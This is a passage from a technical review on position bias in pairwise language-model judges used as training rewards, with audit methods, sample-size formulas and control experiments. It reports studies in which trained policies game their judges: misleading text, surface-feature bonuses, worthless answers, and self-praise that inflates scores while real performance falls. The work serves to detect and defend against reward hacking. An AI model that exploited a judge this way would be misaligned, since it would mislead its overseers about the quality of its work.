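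The share of verdicts for the first answer still varied from batch to batch, so they added a correction. If the judge picks the first answer in 60% of a batch, the advantage of a correct verdict is multiplied by 0.8 when it favors the first answer and by 1.2 when it favors the second. This made the share steadier, but even with a balanced share, many verdicts can still change when the answers are swapped.

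*J1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train judges on both orders of each pair. One version, built on Llama 8B, is also rewarded for consistent verdicts, but many of its verdicts still change when the order is swapped. On PPE Correctness, a set of questions with known answers, its accuracies in the two orders were too close to suggest bias (58.4% and 58.2%), but its verdict changed on 28.7% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, its verdict changed on 26.0% of the pairs, and the accuracies differed by 12.3 points.

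*J4R* criticizes the simpler approach of adding swapped copies to the training data because the judge processes the two copies separately and nothing in the training links them. *J4R* and *MJ1* instead put both orders into one group. This can reduce the bias that a policy would face, but the results for *J1* suggest that developers should still decide how to handle verdicts that change with the order.

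### What policies have learned to exploit

None of these training studies shows a policy that learned to exploit order bias. A brief search of preprints also found no direct demonstration, though it could easily have missed one. There is good evidence that policies exploit other errors that language-model judges make, and one of the experiments showing this used pairwise comparison.

Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and then had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, evaluate the results. In most of their runs, the judge scored one answer at a time. Policies trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning usually reached the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. A larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving away from the original model made no difference.

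In the pairwise run, a Llama-3.1-8B policy was rewarded when one of its attempts beat its others. The researchers tried two judges built on Qwen3-8B, which agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The policy severely exploited the non-reasoning judge, as it had in the single-score runs. So 90% agreement on a fixed test set did little to prevent exploitation once a policy was training against the judge.

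With the reasoning judge, the policy won more than 95% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard before style correction, partly with text that misled the judge. Order bias alone could not produce this result if both orders count equally, because it can't raise a worse answer's win rate above 50%. The policy must have exploited the judge's response to content. The researchers did not measure flip rates on the policy's answers during training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether order bias also contributed.

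Two other studies, neither of which used a pairwise judge, examine which errors a policy exploits and how quickly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used one judge to score single answers against a list of criteria and a second to add a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain surface feature, such as particular words or a particular format. Because the researchers recorded the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to pursue it at the expense of the task.

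The researchers tested four features on two data sets, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in successful answers. On VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, it started at step 116 for the feature with the strongest link to success and at step 478 for the one with the weakest. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

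The same reasoning suggests that, under random order, a policy would be slow to learn that obscure writing can help. Obscure writing helps answers that are behind and hurts those that are ahead, so it would rarely coincide with success early in training. If the policy's answers were always shown in the favoured slot, this obstacle would disappear, because a larger b would raise the reward of every answer.

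*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) makes the prediction more exact. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept when comparing a single answer to a mathematics problem with a reference solution. They defined each type's exposure as how often the policy wrote it before training multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. If 3% of 256 answers per step are of one type and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy collects about 4.6 undeserved rewards per step.

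The policy exploited a judge's error in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The type of worthless answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. Finding a judge's worst error is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will do. The researchers had to add worthless answers to the policy's earlier training data because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers were of any of the 14 types. In the three control runs without this addition, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps.

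All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, where the policy's answers seldom deserved a reward. An undeserved reward on such problems is far above the group's average, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues note that training reinforces a type of answer on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in the group.

If this condition carries over to pairwise judges, it limits where order bias could matter. When a policy's attempts are compared with each other, every comparison has one winner, so the average reward is 0.5 however hard the question is. Under random order, an obscure answer one point worse than the rest earns 0.45, which is below average, so training would discourage it. Against a strong reference answer, the other attempts might earn about 0.27. The obscure answer would then stand out with 0.45 under random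 order, and even more with 0.88 in a fixed favoured slot. If the policy wrote obscurely equally often under both orders, the exposure would be about twice as high in the fixed slot. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation began after roughly half as many steps when exposure was twice as high.

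## How to audit the judge and the trained model

A judge that passes a bias test before training can still show a strong order effect later, because training changes the answers the judge compares. An audit therefore has to test the judge before training, track its verdicts during training, and compare the final model with the starting one.

| Stage | Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
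|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Both orders, each prompt run twice | Order effects, separately from noise | Effects on kinds of text the policy has not written yet |
| Before | The same text in both slots | A preference for a slot or label | Bias on answers that differ, if the judge calls duplicates a tie |
| Before | Close and clear pairs from the task, measured separately | Bias concentrated on close pairs | Later changes in how close the answers are |
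| During | Slot assignment | Slots that never change or depend on the text | Bias that remains when the assignment is random |
| During | Win rate by slot, flip rate and tie share | Growing dependence on order | The reason for the growth |
| After | Both models against one fixed rival, in both orders | Gains that exist in only one slot | Exploitation that works equally well in both slots |
| After | A different judge, then human or verifiable labels | Gains that only the training judge reports | Errors that the new judge or the raters share |

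### Measuring the judge before training

The basic check calls the judge four times per pair, twice with the answers in their original order and twice with them swapped. The evaluator should turn off response caching, which returns a stored reply to a repeated prompt and so makes any judge look perfectly stable.

The audit should use the prompt planned for training, because the wording can change even the direction of the bias. In pairwiseLLM's archived results, DeepSeek-V3 compared the same 190 pairs of writing samples under five prompts. Two of these prompts produced opposite biases, although both told the model to ignore order. The published shares imply that one produced 24 flips, all towards the first slot, while the other produced 22 flips, with 20 towards the second slot.

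The test pairs should come from the intended task. Two attempts by the starting policy at the same question usually make a close pair, and a correct answer next to one with a known error makes a clear one. If training will use strong reference answers, the evaluator should also test pairs that include them. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, puts the correct answer first, then second. The judge Qwen3-4B was more accurate when the correct answer came second, even with no other bias added. Added biases typically had larger effects on hard cases.

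An average over all pairs could hide a larger slot preference on close pairs. Suppose 80% of the test pairs are clear and have a slot preference of 0.01, while the other 20% are close and have a slot preference of 0.20. The average is only 0.048, but comparing a policy's attempts with one another would mostly produce close pairs, where the preference is 0.20.

### The same text in both slots

Putting the same answer in both slots removes every difference in content, but a judge that is allowed to declare a tie can pass this test and still be biased. In *Judging the Judges*, the judges that passed it on 50 pairs still gave conflicting verdicts when the order of two different MT-Bench answers changed. Counting those conflicts as ties raised the share of ties from 4% to 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o.

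Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a similar contrast in a test of racial and gender bias. They asked five models to rank sets of four applications for jobs, loans or emergency care. The models declared a tie in every set where the applications differed only in a name or a minor detail such as a hobby. When the applications differed in quality, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). When asked what the near-identical sets were for, the models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The study can't show whether the models declared ties because they recognised a test or because the content was the same.

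Removing the tie option makes the test more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided forced rankings because position would be the only systematic influence on the answer, but an audit of position bias needs to measure that influence. The evaluator can also add pairs that say the same thing in different words, which a judge may be less likely to recognise as a test. Neither version of the test predicts how often order will decide a real comparison, where the answers differ in content.

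### How many pairs the audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the flip rate, f, and on s, the smallest slot preference worth detecting. Over n pairs, the expected surplus of flips towards the favoured slot is 2ns, and its standard deviation under chance is √(nf). For the sign test to detect the bias in 80% of audits at the 5% level, the expected surplus must be about 2.8 standard deviations. Of these, 1.96 are needed for significance and 0.84 to make a significant result likely. Setting 2ns equal to 2.8√(nf) gives

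n ≈ 2f/s².

The table uses a slightly more exact version of this formula.

| Flip rate | Slot preference 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | 77 | 489 | 1,960 |
| 25% | 47 | 194 | 1,225 | 4,904 |
| 50% | 96 | 391 | 2,451 | 9,809 |

Detecting a slot preference half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. The combination in the first cell is impossible because slot preference can't exceed half the flip rate.

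A small pilot gives a rough flip rate for the formula. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that verdicts from the two orders differed on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. If we treat those as flip rates, an audit would need about 200, 350 and 600 pairs respectively to detect a slot preference of 0.05.

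These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. pairwiseLLM warns that pairs that share a text, like those in its own test, are not independent. Using one pair per question avoids most of the problem.

The guide also warns that a large p-value doesn't show that bias is absent. To pass a judge, the evaluator should set a limit on the bias in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie within it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for a racial difference in job rankings, with a limit of 0.067 places. Their first interval, from −0.15 to 0.20, was too wide to show whether the difference was within the limit. After they collected 12,000 more ranked positions, the interval narrowed to between −0.044 and 0.060, which is inside the limit. An unbiased judge needs slightly more pairs to pass such a test than the table gives for a slot preference equal to the limit.

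### Watching the verdicts during training

During training, the program should record every verdict and the slot of each answer. If it assigns slots at random, the policy's answers should come first in about 49% to 51% of 10,000 comparisons. The evaluator should also check this share separately for long and short answers, because an overall share of 50% can hide a link between slot and length.

If the reward uses only one order, the evaluator can also run the judge on a sample of pairs in the swapped order, for example 200 pairs every 50 training steps. The prompts and rival answers should stay fixed so any change comes from the policy. Comparisons among the policy's own attempts can't show improvement, because their average win rate is always 50%. But their flip rate and tie share can show whether the judge's verdicts depend more on order as training continues.

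A widening gap between the policy's win rates in the two slots means order decides more of its comparisons. If the flip rate rises but the gap doesn't, the cause could be noise or order effects that cancel out. The log should also separate ties the judge declares from ties the tie rule creates, because only the latter come from disagreement between the two orders.

Thirty checks at the 5% level would raise one or two false alarms on average even if nothing changed. Lyu and colleagues counted a judge's error as exploited only when the share of accepted wrong answers of one type was at least 5 points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. Measuring from the starting level also avoids mistaking errors that were already there for something the policy learned. A 5-point threshold would be too sensitive for the gap between slots with 200 pairs, because the margin of error is about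 7 points at a flip rate of 30%.

Wang and colleagues required two signals: a growing gap between the biased and clean rewards, and the spread of the rewarded feature among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that most combinations agreed on. An order audit could similarly require both a wider gap between slots and a higher flip rate before raising an alarm.

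### Comparing the starting and final models

After training, the starting and final models should answer the same new prompts, and the judge should compare each model's answers with those of the same rival in both orders. It should judge both sets at about the same time, even if results for the starting model already exist. Norman and colleagues note that companies sometimes change hosted models without announcing it, and a change in the judge could look like an effect of training.

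Testing with a different judge can show whether the gain depends on the training judge, but the second judge may have the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks, once with a clean reward and once with a bonus for answers that praised themselves. They tested the models on IFBench, where a program can check the answers, and on Arena-Hard, which uses a pairwise judge.

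| Model | IFBench score | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained on the clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with the self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model trained to praise itself was much worse at following instructions, yet it scored highest on Arena-Hard. The researchers suspect that its habits happened to suit the pairwise judge.

Verifiable labels are the stronger check where they exist. Lyu and colleagues hid a rule-based answer checker from the policy and compared it with blind human checks of 200 responses. The two agreed on 195, and in the other five the answer was correct but not in the required format. For essays, the evaluator needs human raters who see the answers in random order and don't know which model wrote each one.

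### An invented audit

Suppose an evaluator compares a policy with a fixed rival on 1,000 prompts before and after training, and the judge can't declare a tie.

| Measure | Starting model | Final model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins from the first slot | 60% | 78% | +18 points |
| Wins from the second slot | 40% | 34% | −6 points |
| Average over both orders | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
| Gap between slots | 20 points | 44 points | +24 points |

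Measured only by first-slot wins, the gain from training appears to be 18 points. Averaged over both orders, it is 6 points, so two-thirds of the apparent gain depends on the slot. With 1,000 prompts, the 6-point gain and the 24-point rise in the gap are both unlikely to be due to chance.

The fall in the policy's win rate from the second slot is the main reason to inspect the answers. If the policy had improved on every prompt and the judge's bias had stayed the same, the policy would have won more often from both slots. Exploitation is only one possible explanation, since the logistic model used earlier can produce these win rates in two ways. Suppose the policy begins 2.1 points better than its rival on half the prompts and 2.1 points worse on the rest.

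| | Starting model | Final model, closer answers | Final model, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality advantage, strong prompts | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Quality advantage, weak prompts | −2.1 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| First-slot bonus, strong prompts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| First-slot bonus, weak prompts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| Wins from the first slot | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Wins from the second slot | 40% | 34% | 34% |

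If the answers have become closer in quality, the policy has become worse where it was strong and improved by more where it was weak, so its average quality has risen. The judge's bonus for the first slot is unchanged, but the bonus now decides more comparisons because fewer have a clear winner. If the policy is instead exploiting the judge, its answers are no better than before, and it has learned to write text that makes the judge rely more on order. The win rates are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two.

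An evaluator can use an independent measure of quality to test whether the order effect grew after training because the answers in each pair became closer in quality. Experts or an answer checker first rate the difference in quality within each pair. The evaluator then compares pairs from the starting and final models that have the same difference. If closeness explains the growth, these pairs should show the same order effect before and after training. A larger effect in the final model's pairs would point to something in the text.

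The evaluator can then test whether the wording contributes to the order effect by having an editor restate the final model's answers plainly, without changing their content, and having the judge compare them with the rival's answers again. If the gap in results between the two slots shrinks but experts rate the quality the same, the original wording caused part of the order effect. When reading the answers, it is most useful to start with prompts where the starting model lost in both orders but the final model wins from one slot. Vague claims and missing conclusions in those answers would be suspicious, while corrected mistakes would suggest real improvement.

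A second training run with the same judge can test whether the reward encouraged obscure writing. This run would reward only wins in both orders, so obscure writing would earn less reward. If the gap grew just as much, the more likely explanation would be that the answers had become closer in quality. Both causes could also be present, and the matched pairs would then show how much of the wider gap remains after accounting for quality.

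### Building a judge that should fail

An audit that finds no exploitation is convincing only if it could have found some. A positive control tests this with a judge built to favour one slot.

In the simplest version, a program replaces a random 10% of an unbiased judge's verdicts with wins for the first slot. This creates a slot preference of 0.05, which the audit should recover. The planted bias should be as small as the smallest bias that matters. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences between groups in their rankings. They recovered 0.48 places when the true difference was 0.50 and 0.08 when it was 0.10, but the interval for the smaller difference ran from −0.07 to 0.22. Their controls worked reliably only for differences of 0.25 or more, which is larger than the effects in dispute.

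Random replacements test the measurement, but not whether the audit can detect exploitation. They don't depend on the text, so a policy whose answers go into random slots can't learn to exploit them. A training run against a judge with these replacements is a useful negative control, since the audit should detect the judge's bias but find no growth in the gap due to exploitation.

The policy can exploit the bias only if the bias responds to something the policy can write. For example, the judge could always choose the first slot when the policy's answer has no direct conclusion, while the program always puts that answer first. Leaving out the conclusion would then win every time. A policy that learned this would win almost every comparison when its answer is in the first slot and almost none when it is in the second, and an audit that missed this would be useless. A second control with random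 slots and a weaker bias would be closer to real training.

A policy may never learn to exploit the planted weakness. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer outside the requested answer box, and their policy exploited it from step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. But in two of the eight settings that Wang and colleagues tried, the policy never exploited the planted bonus. Such a run can't show whether the audit detects exploitation. The evaluator should record how often the policy writes the rewarded feature and, if the feature is too rare, add examples of it to the policy's earlier training data. Logging the planted part of the reward separately also shows when exploitation began, so the evaluator can measure how long the audit took to detect it.

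### The protocol of Norman and colleagues

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for checking a judge before it goes into use:

1. Report agreement with the labels after correcting for chance, for example with Cohen's kappa.
2. Judge each pair in both orders and report |P(first) − 0.5|.
3. Measure repeat stability over at least three runs at temperature zero, with caching off.
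4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeat stability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol would stop an evaluator from mistaking a stable judge for a fair one, and it is easy enough to run that it makes a sensible minimum. But the paper gives no reason for the limit of 0.10. The same figure appears in a prediction, dated 14 April 2026, that at least one judge would have stability above 0.95 and bias above 0.10. By then, the researchers had measured the two judges that fit this description, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They disclose that earlier results shaped their predictions, and they don't claim to have formally registered those predictions.

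A limit of 0.10 may have looked natural because, of the 11 judges measured by that date, only those two had a reported bias above 0.058. Any limit between 0.058 and 0.125 would have singled out the same two judges, so the data don't favour 0.10 over 0.07 or 0.12.

The fifth step also exempts less stable judges from the limit. For a judge with a stability of 0.93 and a bias of 0.15, the second step would require the bias to be reported, but the protocol sets no limit on it. Ties can also make an unbiased judge fail, because a tie rate of 20% is enough to produce a reported bias of 0.10 if ties stay in the total.

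A general limit of 0.10 is too loose for a judge used as a training reward. At that limit, the favoured slot wins 60% of comparisons on average, as it did at the start of the invented audit. If the policy's answer is always in that slot, its position would add about 10 points to its win rate against an equally good rival. The limit also applies to an average over benchmark pairs, and the policy's own attempts may be much closer to each other in quality.

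A better limit would depend on how the reward uses the verdicts. With a fixed slot, an evaluator who wants position to add no more than 2 points could require a slot preference below 0.02. Checking this takes more than 1,200 pairs at a flip rate of 25%. If all of a policy's attempts at a prompt share a slot, most of the constant bias cancels, and the larger danger is that some kinds of answer get a bigger bonus from the slot than others. The evaluator should then compare slot preference between, for example, vague and direct answers of equal quality. Detecting a difference between two kinds takes about twice as many pairs of each kind as detecting a slot preference of the same size in one kind.

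### Other published procedures

Other audits cover some of what the protocol leaves out. Besides its paired test for direction, pairwiseLLM recommends analysing each combination of model, prompt and reasoning setting separately and keeping the raw verdicts. Its workflow doesn't include rerunning identical prompts, which the excess measure of Lukassen and colleagues requires.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, swaps the order of two high-quality answers and measures whether the judge's preference stays the same. Comparisons late in training are more like these than like comparisons between a good answer and a bad one. However, the score measures only consistency, not whether the judge prefers the better answer.

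These procedures examine only the judge, whereas the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues also covers the starting policy. To estimate exposure, they sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy and recorded their predictions before training. Wang and colleagues instead use a language-model agent to read the prompts, answers and scores in a training log and look for the step at which exploitation began.

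An evaluator could adapt exposure to pairwise judging by sorting the starting policy's answers into kinds and multiplying each kind's frequency by the amount that presentation order raises its win rate. If 5% of answers lack a conclusion and order raises their win rate by 30 percentage points, order adds 1.5 undeserved wins per 100 answers. The evaluator could then watch the kinds with the highest exposure during training, though nobody has yet shown that exposure predicts what a policy learns from a pairwise judge.
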